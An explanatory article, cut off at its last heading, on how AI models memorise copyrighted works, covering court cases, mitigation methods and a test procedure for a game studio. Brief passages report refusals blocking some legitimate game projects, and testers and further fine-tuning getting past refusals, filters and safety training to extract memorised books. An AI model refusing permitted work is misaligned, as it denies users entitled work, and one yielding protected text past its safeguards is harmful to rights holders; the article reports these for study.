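GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs. CMS reports that Suno attributed the outputs mainly to GEMA's prompts, which resembles what Haviv and colleagues argue about the user. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court's AI ruling 'remarkable'*, the judges instead saw Suno as the main creator of the infringing output because fairly simple prompts had repeatedly produced identical or very similar lyrics and melodies.

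According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges also heard about academic research on extraction and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still count as copies. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that the judges did their own musical analysis and ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in the model's parameters.

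Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that GEMA's claim covered the compositions, not the recordings. The owner of a game's theme could make a similar claim if a model generated the same tune with different instruments.

Neither ruling is secure. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that the Suno judgment wasn't yet enforceable. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling doesn't independently support the first.

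The EU's highest court is considering a separate case about Google's Gemini. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in England reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because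 it didn't store Getty's photographs.

The difference in evidence partly explains the conflict with the Munich ruling. GEMA had outputs that matched particular songs. Getty argued that making the model had involved copying, which didn't depend on finding a particular photograph in the weights. According to the Getty judgment, a single training image has "only a limited impact" on the weights. That is true of most images but not necessarily of those a model has memorised. In 2023, researchers prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with the name Ann Graham Lotz and got a nearly exact copy of a training photograph. Getty would have had a stronger case with comparable results for its own pictures.

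Getty got the model to produce its watermark, which led to a narrow win on trademarks. Haviv and colleagues point out that Getty used prompts that closely followed its real captions, so the results are weak evidence of what ordinary users would see. Getty's appeal on copyright was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

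### Bartz, Kadrey and other US rulings

When Lemley and Cooper published their essay in 2026, no US court had decided whether a model's weights are a copy. Judges had mostly rejected a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation) of everything it trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that claim "nonsensical". In May 2026, another judge rejected a similar claim about the outputs of a music generator in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*. But in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists revised their complaint to say that Stable Diffusion contains their works in mathematical form, and in 2024 the judge found that claim plausible enough to proceed, without deciding whether it was true.

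In June 2025, US District Judge William Alsup assumed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, but he still held that training on the books was fair use. The authors hadn't claimed that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had filters to prevent it. The fair use ruling did not cover the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

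In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs tried to show that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to bring out memorised text produced no more than about 50 words from any book. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that Meta's use of their books harmed the market for those books. The plaintiffs included Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, but not J. K. Rowling, whose first *Harry Potter* book Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce.

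As of mid-2026, only trial courts had ruled on whether training is fair use. In October 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss authors' claims that outputs from OpenAI's models, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, infringed their copyrights. If that reasoning holds, a model's output could infringe the copyright in a role-playing game's story without repeating any of its dialogue.

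### Suits over code and characters

The best-known suit over code, *Doe v. GitHub*, began in November 2022. Anonymous programmers accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of letting Copilot reproduce their code without the required credits and licence terms. Copilot's version of the *Quake III* routine, with the wrong author and licence, is an example of the harm they described, but they needed examples from their own code. In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed their claim that Copilot removes copyright information because they hadn't shown that it produced identical copies of their work. He noted that a study they cited found that Copilot rarely outputs memorised code in ordinary use. Claims over open-source licences continued, and the programmers asked an appeals court to decide whether copies must be identical.

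In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over its image generator. Midjourney says its training is fair use. The studios' complaint sets Midjourney's outputs beside pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. As with any claim over a character, the studios don't need to show that the weights contain a particular picture. A game publisher could assemble similar evidence for Mario or Pikachu with a few dozen prompts.

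Lemley and Cooper discuss many of the AI lawsuits but mention none by a game company. More than a hundred cases are pending, so such a suit may still exist. Game publishers' best-documented response to AI copying has been to send takedown notices against individual projects.

### Test results that have carried weight in court

Close matches to the claimant's own works, produced by short, simple prompts, have been the most effective evidence. In Munich, they helped GEMA show that the models had memorised the songs and that the company was responsible for the outputs. A game studio would therefore do better to ask for a quest's dialogue by the quest's title than to paste in half the dialogue, although a chatbot might refuse the simpler request. The studio would also need to disable web search so that the test measures only recall.

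Proof that the work was in the training data also helped. In the Munich cases nobody disputed that it was, so the court only had to decide whether the outputs matched by coincidence. None of these rulings appears to have depended on a membership inference score.

The thresholds researchers use for memorisation don't correspond to legal ones. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a 1982 ruling that a mug infringed the film *E.T.* with the words "E.T. Phone Home!!", a phrase far too short to show memorisation. A model may also recite a standard copyright notice of well over 50 tokens without infringing anything. A famous line from a game might be protected even though it is too short for a prefix-suffix test, and a long match in a licence file would not help the studio's case.

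Courts have given less guidance on works that a model reproduces only occasionally. The model in GEMA reproduced the songs repeatedly, while the model in Kadrey reproduced hardly any of the books' text. If a model produced a game's script once in a thousand attempts, a US court would have no clear precedent for deciding whether the weights contained a copy.

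## Removing or blocking memorised works

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing songs in its model's parameters. An output filter can't do this, because it can keep a song from reaching users but doesn't change the weights.

A work has been removed from a model if the weights hold no more of it than the weights of a model that never trained on it. It is suppressed if the weights still hold it but something, such as a filter, makes it unlikely to appear in the output. An ordinary user may see no difference, but suppression can fail when someone finds a better prompt or trains the model further, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

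### Leaving works out of the training data

The surest way to keep a work out of a model's weights is not to train on it. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open-weight family, explains that the models' developers honoured authors' opt-outs when assembling the data, because later training can undo any safeguard in a model that people can download.

The strictest approach is to train only on openly licensed and public-domain material. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources and used it to train Comma, the model that struggled with the *Quake* routine. Comma has 7 billion weights and performs about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of that size, which were trained with a similar amount of computation. Those models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that a leading commercial model could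 do without unlicensed data. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) had Comma write short biographies and found that web searches supported only 16% of its claims, probably in part because it is a small model.

Kandpal and colleagues left out several large collections because people often repost works under false licences. For the same reason, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand instead of trusting the licence labels on individual videos.

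A model trained only on openly licensed text may still have trained on a good deal of a game's script. Many wikis have open licences, and the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed and public domain text, includes wikis. The editors of a fan wiki can license their own plot summaries, but not the dialogue they quote. Similarly, a volunteer decompilation of a game could pass an automatic licence check if it was posted under a permissive licence.

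A developer can instead keep most of the data and delete a list of named works. This is cheaper, but deleting exact matches isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues deleted sequences from the training data and retrained their models, the models still completed up to 40% of those sequences. The share was about the same for models with 350 million and 2.8 billion weights. Deletion also doesn't change a finished model until the developer retrains it, which He and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

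### Removing duplicates

Deduplication keeps one copy of a repeated text and deletes the rest. It reduces memorisation without requiring anyone to decide which works are protected. Its main drawback is the computing time needed to compare trillions of tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that deduplication also tends to improve models, and that heavily filtered and deduplicated web text has produced better models than hand-picked collections.

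Most deduplication looks for exact repeats, or for whole documents that are nearly the same. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much the remaining near-copies contribute to memorisation. They planted invented 100-token passages in the training data, along with altered versions, and compared the effect of each altered version with that of an exact copy. A version with 10 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half the tokens replaced had 0.13 to 0.19. Shared wording explained most of the effect, and shared meaning added little.

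They also searched SlimPajama, a training dataset that its makers had already deduplicated by document. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies with about a tenth of the tokens changed. If each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy and the effects add up, deleting all but one exact copy would still leave the equivalent of about 1,800 exact copies. Game dialogue is likely to have many such near-copies, because one wiki puts the speaker's name before each line, another uses a table, and a subtitle file has no names.

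### Changing how the model trains

Changing the order of the training data is an easy way to reduce memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that their models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised passages more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. They recommend putting sensitive material early. However, developers often save their best data for the end, and the experiment used models with only 1 billion weights.

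Another method changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The goldfish loss, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), ignores a small share of the tokens, so the model is never trained to predict them. A formula chooses which tokens to skip based on the words just before them, so an exact repeat of a passage has the same gaps every time. To reproduce the passage, the model has to guess the token at each gap, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output differ from the original. If the loss skips one token in 50 and the model guesses right half the time, it will get through the ten gaps in a 500-token passage about once in a thousand attempts.

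*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without the goldfish loss. It scored them using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original text appears in the output in the right order. After 128 exposures to a text, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 out of 1 on most passages. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on other tasks.

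The Apertus developers then used the method on models of 8 and 70 billion weights. They planted texts from Project Gutenberg in the training data up to 128 times, and both models scored about 0.18, the same as for texts outside the training data. In the larger model's output, the longest exact match averaged only five to seven tokens. The developers had no matching model trained with the ordinary loss for comparison, so some of the benefit may be due to the size of the training data, about 15 trillion tokens.

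The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different forms. A single extra line break changes which tokens the formula skips, so the model can learn the words skipped in one version from another. A popular game's script could be memorised in the same way if several fan sites copied and reformatted it.

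### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a formal limit on copying. For every protected work C, they compare the real model, p, with a "safe" model that had no access to C. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every work C:

Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

Here p(· | x) stands for the probabilities the model gives to all possible outputs, and Δ measures how far they differ from the safe model's, in bits. In the strict version, Δ is the largest value of log₂(p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)) for any output y. No output can then be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it is from the safe model, so:

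P(copy of C from p) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(copy of C from safe_C)

If k is 20, the multiplier is about a million. If the safe model would produce a page of a game's script by chance once in 10³⁰ attempts, the real model would produce it at most about once in 10²⁴.

Vyas and colleagues build such a model by splitting the training data in two, putting each protected work in only one half, and training a model on each half. They then combine the models so that an output is likely only if both give it a reasonable probability. If one model has memorised a quest's dialogue and the other was not trained on it, the combined model is very unlikely to reproduce the dialogue. But if each half contains a different wiki's transcript of the quest, both models may memorise it and the protection fails. The developer must therefore find every copy before splitting the data, and must also pay to train and run two models.

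The limit applies only to outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could encode its entire training set in its weights and still not violate copyright under their approach, as long as it never generated anything similar to a protected work. The Munich court would presumably still object to such a model.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can output a protected work word for word. Near access-freeness limits each response separately, so a user who sends many prompts can collect a few bits of the work from each response. At ten bits per response, a thousand responses could in principle carry enough information for a page of dialogue. A single prompt can also be enough, even if it describes only the work's unprotected ideas. Cohen's proofs rely on training methods designed to fail, and he accepts that near access-freeness may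 still be useful in many natural settings. The legal objection is harder to avoid. Cohen cites scholars who argue that copying a work is still infringement even if you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which compares the real model with one trained without the work or anything derived from it. If a user would have at most a small chance, β, of copying the work with the second model, the chance with the real model must be no more than κ. Differentially private training adds noise so that no single item has much influence. It can provide this guarantee if the developer first removes duplicates, which for a game include reposted files and derivative works such as fan comics.

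### Unlearning and concept erasure

Developers use unlearning to try to remove a work from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They typically train the model to do worse on the work's text, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities.

Wei and colleagues tested three such methods on a model with 8 billion weights that had seen certain book passages 256 times. They tried to remove half of those passages and keep the rest. They also had a nearly identical model that had never seen any of the passages, so they knew what complete removal would look like. All three methods brought the model closer to that result on the passages to be removed, but also damaged its performance on the ones it was supposed to keep. An attempt to remove one visual novel's script could similarly make a model worse at writing dialogue for any visual novel.

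Concept erasure tries to stop an image model from drawing a character when a prompt names it. A developer might fine-tune the model so that "Mario" produces a generic plumber. The model may still draw the character from a description, as DALL-E 3 did when it blocked names. Concept erasure also doesn't remove any particular screenshot the model has memorised. A tester should therefore try indirect prompts and the original captions of training images before accepting a claim that a character has been erased.

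### Filters, refusals and instructions

The remaining methods act when someone uses the model. The provider can use a system prompt, an instruction added to every conversation, to tell the model not to reproduce copyrighted text. Further training can teach the model to refuse requests for such text. Filters compare the output with a list of protected works and block matches.

He and colleagues compared several of these methods on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. Their own method, Anchored Decoding, applies near access-freeness as the model generates text. At each step it blends the probabilities of a large model with those of a small one trained on openly licensed text, and limits how far the result can move from the small model's probabilities. When the large model starts to reproduce a novel, the two models' probabilities usually differ sharply, and the limit pulls the output away from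 the original.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, paired with a small licensed model called TinyComma. It gives the best quality each method achieved while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models:

| Method | Claims supported by web searches | Fluency (out of 5) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Didn't reach 75% | Didn't reach 75% | None |
| Blocking listed word sequences | 37% | 3.2 | None |
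| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | About 1.1 times |
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 | Not applicable |

The system prompt failed in tests by He and colleagues, but it may work on chatbots, because they used base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. The blocking method checked against only one retrieved passage, and a provider with the complete book might do better. Anchored Decoding still looks like a good compromise for a provider that can run both models. However, its guarantee limits only the average difference between the models, so an individual output can exceed that limit. It would also offer little protection for game dialogue that the licensed model had learned from a wiki.

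Text filters work poorly on code because a rewritten function can behave the same as the original without sharing any long sequence with it. Running every suggestion to check its behaviour would be too slow while a programmer is typing. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing functions with similar meaning from the training data instead, though they didn't test this. A filter also needs a copy of the code it protects, and many studios would hesitate to hand over their source.

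Refusals can block too little or too much. Persistent testers got past them and extracted books from models, while Anthropic's rule against recreating games stopped some legitimate projects.

### How well image safeguards work

Majhi and Bagchi tested several methods meant to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from reproducing memorised pictures. Some insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Attention rescaling changes how strongly each part of the prompt influences the picture, and embedding optimisation adjusts the prompt's numerical form before image generation begins. For each method, they generated new control images as before and repeated their audit with the same control on false discoveries.

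| Method | Pictures certified by the audit | Pictures with at least one close match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Random words | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers | 10 | 22 |
| Attention rescaling | 6 | 17 |
| Embedding optimisation, standard | 0 | 21 |
| Embedding optimisation, stronger | 0 | 9 |

Random changes to the prompt removed about two thirds of the certified pictures, attention rescaling removed five sixths, and embedding optimisation removed all of them. Typical similarity fell for all 36 pictures under every method, so the improvement is real. But the audit measures a picture's typical output, and the last column shows that occasional close matches remained. A game studio that finds no copies in three or four attempts could easily have missed them.

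The re-test measures how well these methods suppress outputs. None of them changes the weights, and anyone running the model at home can leave them out. Suppression can also leave memorised text in the weights. AI companies have told courts that they rely on safety training, system prompts and filters to prevent copying, but the long passages that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* recovered through further training must have been in the weights while those safeguards kept them out of the outputs.

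### Removing one game

Suppose a developer agrees to remove a game from the data for its next model. Deleting the official files is easy, and for most games it will make little difference, because the developer probably never had them. What the model knows about the game comes mainly from other people's copies and descriptions:

| Material left behind | What a model could still learn |
|---|---|
| Fan wikis and subtitle files | Dialogue, item descriptions, rules |
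| Videos and their transcripts | Spoken lines, music, the look of each level |
| Screenshots in reviews | Textures and interface art, usually altered by lighting or compression |
| Fan art and merchandise photographs | The characters' designs |
| Reposted code and decompilations | The program, often with new names |

An opt-out on the studio's website doesn't cover copies of its work on other sites. To find those copies, the model developer would need to search the training data for distinctive lines, character names and near-copies of the art, and would still miss a new drawing of the hero if the caption didn't name the character. A takedown notice can get a leaked repository removed from GitHub, but not from a dataset that someone has already downloaded.

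Removing everything about a game would also delete legitimate reviews and discussions, and leave the model unable to answer simple questions about the game. A studio may do better to ask for removal of only the items that matter most. Leaked source code is a good candidate because its text is distinctive and it has little legitimate use. A famous character is harder to remove because the model learns the same design from thousands of different pictures.

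### What to ask vendors, and what Steam requires

Studios that use AI tools worry that a tool will put someone else's work in their game. They can ask the vendor where the training data came from, including any data used for fine-tuning, and who licensed it. A licence for a dataset may not be enough. Kandpal and colleagues note that the licences for several large web datasets cover the collection but not the documents in it. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but the summary needn't list individual works.

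A vendor that says it has removed a work should be able to say whether it retrained the model or added a filter. It should also be willing to share test results for comparable works, with the prompts and the number of attempts.

Many vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to cover some of the customer's costs if an output infringes copyright. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in 2023, requires customers to use its safeguards and excludes deliberate attempts to infringe. A studio should check whether the promise still applies if an artist edits the output or names another game in the prompt. Even a generous indemnity only pays money, so it won't put a game back on sale if a copyright claim gets it removed during launch week.

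Steam's rules, in place since January 2024, require developers to disclose AI-generated content in their games and to promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing. If a game generates content while people play, the developer must also describe the safeguards against illegal output. Valve shows much of the disclosure on the game's store page. The rules don't require the developer to identify the model's training data or test it for memorised works, so a game could meet the disclosure requirement and still contain a copied texture, which would break the developer's promise to Valve.

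## How to test a model for one specific game

No published study appears to have tested a model for a single game from start to finish. The procedure below combines methods that researchers developed for books, code and pictures, and nobody has validated the combination as a whole:

1. State the claim precisely enough that a test could refute it.
2. List the reference items, and record when and where each became public.
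3. Choose control items from the same studio that were never published or that postdate the model's training.
4. Turn off web search, file access and memory of earlier conversations.
5. Fix the prompts, number of draws, measures and thresholds before the first run.
6. Run the reference and control items in exactly the same way.
7. Compare the two match rates.
8. Have a person inspect every match and discard boilerplate, engine code and shared libraries.

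Suppose the studio behind the badger game published the game's source code in 2019 and now wants to know whether a model can reproduce it.

### The claim and the reference items

A test needs a more specific claim than "the model copied our game". One such claim is that, given the start of a published function, the model writes the rest near-verbatim more often than it does for comparable unpublished functions. Dialogue and textures each need their own claim, because a model that has memorised a game's script may be unable to reproduce any of its code.

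Whether an item can serve as a reference depends on when it was published. A model's stated cutoff is only the latest date of its training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have scraped a given site long before then, so a function published a month before the cutoff may never have reached the model. They also note that developers sometimes update a model without changing its official cutoff. It is safest to leave out anything first published within several months before or after the cutoff.

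The tester should also record how many copies of each function are public, then draw the reference items at random from all functions above a minimum length. If the tester picks the 200 most widely copied functions instead, the result will apply only to those.

### Choosing controls for a game

A control function should resemble the reference functions in everything except whether it was published. Ideally, it has the same programming language, engine, length and purpose, so that, for example, code for saving progress is compared with other code for saving progress. The language alone can make a large difference. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, the reference model reproduced near-verbatim 4.3% of one set of Rust functions and 1.2% of the Python functions in CraneCode.

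| Source of controls | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Server code, internal tools, cancelled games | The same programmers wrote it, and it never left the studio | It may share code with the published game |
| A game released after the model's cutoff | It is safer to send to a provider if its code is already public | Studios often reuse older code |
| New functions written for the test | They do the same job as the originals | The programmer must not have seen the originals |

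A function that the studio never released does not necessarily count as "never published", because volunteers may have decompiled and posted it. Server code is a safer choice than a cut feature that is still in the shipped files, which fans also search for unused textures and dialogue.

A game released after the model's training cutoff may still contain older material, so it needs checking. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) offers a useful method. The researchers needed scientific papers that their models hadn't seen, so they collected about 25,000 from after the cutoff and removed any whose title or abstract closely matched an earlier preprint. They then searched the web by hand for earlier versions of 200 randomly chosen papers. A studio could similarly compare the functions it uses as controls with its older games and public repositories.

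Newer material may also be harder for a model because it is newer. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, faced this problem when they tested whether OpenAI's models recognised paragraphs from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, the publisher that O'Reilly founded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on text from behind the publisher's paywall. GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff, scored 0.56. The researchers took the gap as evidence that changes in language over time didn't explain GPT-4o's score. The check is sensible, but the smaller model may just have been worse at the task.

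Controls should also do the same job as the references. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026), coding agents were given the original code of six open-source Python projects and rewrote them. The rewrites used 54% of the outside libraries that the originals used, compared with about 10% for unrelated projects. Programs that one of the researchers wrote independently for the same tasks also used 54%, so this overlap can come from the task rather than from copying. Any face-swapping program needs much the same libraries, just as any platform game needs code for jumping.

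To convince others, the studio shouldn't pick the controls itself. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* warns that an accuser could create a false difference by supplying unsuitable held-out material. An independent person could draw the controls at random from a list of eligible functions. The paper also notes that few owners set aside material to use as controls. A studio could start doing so with its next game.

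### Cutting off other sources

Each request should start a new conversation, with web search, uploaded files, saved memories and custom instructions turned off. The tester should save the full transcript with the date, the settings and the exact model version.

A coding agent also needs a machine without access to the game's code. In the protein-tool study by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, the agents had no general internet access but could install software packages from an approved list. Public packages may include engine code or even a copy of the game's own code, so allowing installs during a game test could leak that code to the agent. The tester should install whatever the agent needs, check it for such code, and then disconnect the machine from the network.

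To test a commercial model on unpublished code, the studio has to send that code to the provider. Meeus and colleagues note that AI developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions. The studio's secret code could therefore end up in the next model's training data, and it would then no longer work as a control. An account setting or contract may forbid this, but the studio can't easily check that the provider complies. For commercial models, it is better to use only controls that are already public, such as code from a later game. The studio can keep its unpublished code for open-weight models that it runs on its own machines.

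### Fixing the plan

A written plan for the badger game's code might read as follows:

- **Prompt:** the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, with the instruction "Complete this function".
- **Draws:** ten per function, for references and controls alike.
- **Match:** at least one of the ten outputs has a BLEU score of 0.75 or more against the original.
- **Comparison:** a one-sided Fisher exact test at the 5% level.

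The prompt leaves out the game's name because the model may recognise a published title but not an unpublished one, so including names would make the two sets of requests different.

Meeus and colleagues describe the best way to prompt chatbots in such tests as an open question, so the tester will probably have to try several wordings. The tester should try them on a few spare functions that won't count towards the result. If a tester tries ten wordings on the real items and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level could be as high as 40%. Ahmed and colleagues tuned Gemini's settings on *Harry Potter* and then used the same settings for every book. Those settings weren't the best for all of the books, but that is an acceptable drawback of a fixed plan.

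The controls must also be final before anyone sees results. Moumoula and colleagues lengthened their independently written control programs after seeing some first results, because the first versions were much shorter than the agents' rewrites. They disclosed the change and had a good reason for it, but it reversed the result for one project. The rewrites had shared 8.3 percentage points more of the original program's distinctive details than the control did, and after the change they shared 2.5 points less.

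### Running the test

The tester should mix reference and control requests in random order, so that any change to the service during the run affects both groups. The requests should be ordinary, without tricks for getting past a refusal. Such tricks test what a determined attacker can extract, which is a different question, and they may break the provider's terms.

Refusals, empty replies and server errors all count as no result. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted the same one. The plan should allow the same number of retries for both groups.

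Refusals can also distort the comparison if they are more common for the references. If the service refuses 80 of the 200 published functions and produces no match for the other 120, the result applies only to those 120. The 80 refused functions may include the best-known ones in the game.

### How access changes the test

If a model has open weights and public training data, the tester should search the data before running any tests. If the data doesn't contain the game's functions or close copies of them, the model can't have memorised them from that data. The tester can then use any matches to estimate how often matches arise by chance or from shorter shared fragments. If the functions are present, the tester can count the copies and may be able to use an earlier version of the model as a reference model.

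If the weights are open but the training data isn't, the tester can still compute the probability the model assigns to each function, rather than sampling until the function appears. The whole test can run offline, so unpublished controls stay private. But the tester has to infer from the model's outputs whether the game's code was in the training data.

A tester can see only a commercial model's outputs, and the result applies to one version on one date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was no longer available in the Claude app within three months of the tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

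### A worked example

Suppose the tester runs 200 published functions and 200 controls, with these invented results:

| | Near-verbatim match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Published functions | 9 | 191 |
| Controls | 1 | 199 |

The Fisher exact test asks how often chance would split the ten matches this unevenly. If publication made no difference, the ten would be a random selection from the 400 functions. The p-value is the probability that at least nine of them are published ones:

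p = [C(200, 9) × C(200, 1) + C(200, 10)] / C(400, 10) ≈ 0.0091 + 0.0009 ≈ 0.010

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A split this uneven would happen about once in a hundred tests if the two groups were alike.

The match rate is 4.5% for the published functions and 0.5% for the controls, so about eight of the nine matches are beyond what we would expect at the control rate. With only nine matches, the true rate for the published functions could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%.

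If inspection confirms the matches, this result supports the claim that the model reproduces some of the game's published code more often than chance explains. The most likely reason is that it trained on that code or a copy of it. The result doesn't show that the developer scraped the studio's own repository, that the model could write out the whole game, or that any output infringes copyright. The 0.010 figure is also not the probability that the model never trained on the code.

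The calculation treats the functions as independent, but they may not be, because a model that has memorised one file may reproduce several functions from it. If the nine matches came from only two files, the tester should count files instead. Two matching files out of 40, compared with one out of 40 controls, give a p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence of memorisation.

Sample size also matters. With 200 functions in each group, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least five reference matches if there are no control matches, and at least seven if there is one. If the model reproduces 1% of the game's functions, the tester can expect only about two reference matches, so this test would usually miss the reproduction.

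### When nothing matches

Suppose instead that none of the 200 published functions produces a match. In 200 independent trials with no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The meaning of this bound depends on what the trials were. If they were 200 randomly chosen functions, up to 1.5% of all eligible functions might still produce a match under the same plan, which is 300 functions in a game with 20,000 eligible ones. If they were 200 draws for a single function, the bound applies only to the chance of getting that function in one draw.

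With either design, a studio can conclude that the model rarely outputs this code in response to these requests, but not that the code was absent from the training data or that the weights don't contain it.

### Inspecting the matches

The inspector should look at every match without knowing which group it came from, because the numbers alone don show whether the code is the game's own or was borrowed by the studio. Standard routines, engine code, shared libraries, licence notices and anything already in the prompt should be discarded and counted as non-matches.

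Discarding matches that are engine code can change the conclusion. If the inspector discards three of the nine published functions for this reason, six remain against one control function, and the p-value rises from 0.010 to 0.061. If the inspector also discards the control match, the p-value falls to 0.015. An inspector who knew which function was the control could be tempted to choose which matches to discard to get a particular result.

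A web search can show where else the code appears. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that takes code generated in GitHub Copilot, finds similar code on the web and reports its licence. It works even when the model's training data is secret, but a similar page isn't necessarily the one the model trained on. The inspector shouldn't paste a matched control into an online search, since that would publish it.

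One long, distinctive match can be better evidence than the p-value. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on how often such a match would occur without training:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and a passage could plausibly have continued in a billion ways, the chance of a match by luck is at most one in a million. This calculation assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, which is far from true of routine code. The assumption is more reasonable for a comment that contains a studio's private joke and a spelling mistake.

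### Changing the design for textures

Pictures usually can't be sorted into clear matches and failures, so the tester scores each texture separately. The tester describes each texture in words, generates the same number of pictures for every reference and control, and uses a copy detector to compare each picture with the texture it was meant to resemble. A reference texture's p-value depends on how many controls score at least as high. The prompts contain only descriptions, so the studio never has to upload its unpublished art.

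The number of controls limits what this test can find. With N controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). If the tester checks 40 textures and wants to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, flagging just one texture requires a p-value of 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which takes 799 controls. With 300 controls, the procedure can flag textures only if it flags at least three. A studio with little unpublished art would do better to test its ten most distinctive textures, for which 199 controls are enough.

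Extra pictures for the same control can't replace extra controls. When Majhi and Bagchi pooled all the control pictures and drew random sets from the pool, the control scores looked about a third as variable as they really were, and the audit flagged 47 pictures instead of 36. In their data, two generated pictures per item were enough to measure typical similarity, but finding occasional copies takes more.

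Textures that share a design, such as the colour variants of one brick wall, should count as one item. Majhi and Bagchi repeated their Stable Diffusion 2 audit with families of pictures instead of single pictures, using controls chosen for each family, and flagged 27 of 56 families. A repeating texture should also be compared at several offsets, because a model could reproduce the wall with the bricks shifted sideways.

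### Changing the design for functional equivalence

An execution test works best on functions with arbitrary values that nobody could work out from the prompt, such as item drop rates. The tester should choose and save the test inputs before generating any code. Meeus and colleagues warn that an agent may build a different set of tests each time.

Chance matches are more common here. In that study, the reference model matched the behaviour of up to 6.3% of functions in one set. If 12 of the badger game's 200 controls match and 20 of its 200 published functions do, the excess is eight functions, as in the earlier example, but the p-value is about 0.10 instead of 0.010. A tester would need several hundred functions in each group to reliably detect a difference of four percentage points.

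Choosing controls is also harder, because fans may have put the badger's damage formula on a wiki, while no wiki describes the formula in a cancelled game. The tester can reduce this problem by picking behaviour that players haven't documented, such as an odd rounding rule or a bug with no visible effect.

A low text-similarity score is poor evidence that an agent rebuilt a whole game independently of the original code. In 54 runs, Moumoula and colleagues asked agents that had a project's original source to redesign the project completely. Forty-two of the rewrites scored below 25% on JPlag, the plagiarism detector used in the chardet dispute. Twenty-two scored no higher than rewrites of different projects did against each other. The 1.3% score for chardet 7.0.0 could therefore come from an independent program or from a rewrite by an agent that had the old code open.

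The scores also varied widely between runs with the same agent and prompt. Three attempts at one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Anyone could publish only the lowest of several scores, so a tester should repeat each rebuild and report every result. In that study, the session record was the only evidence that the agent had the original code.

### Interpreting the findings

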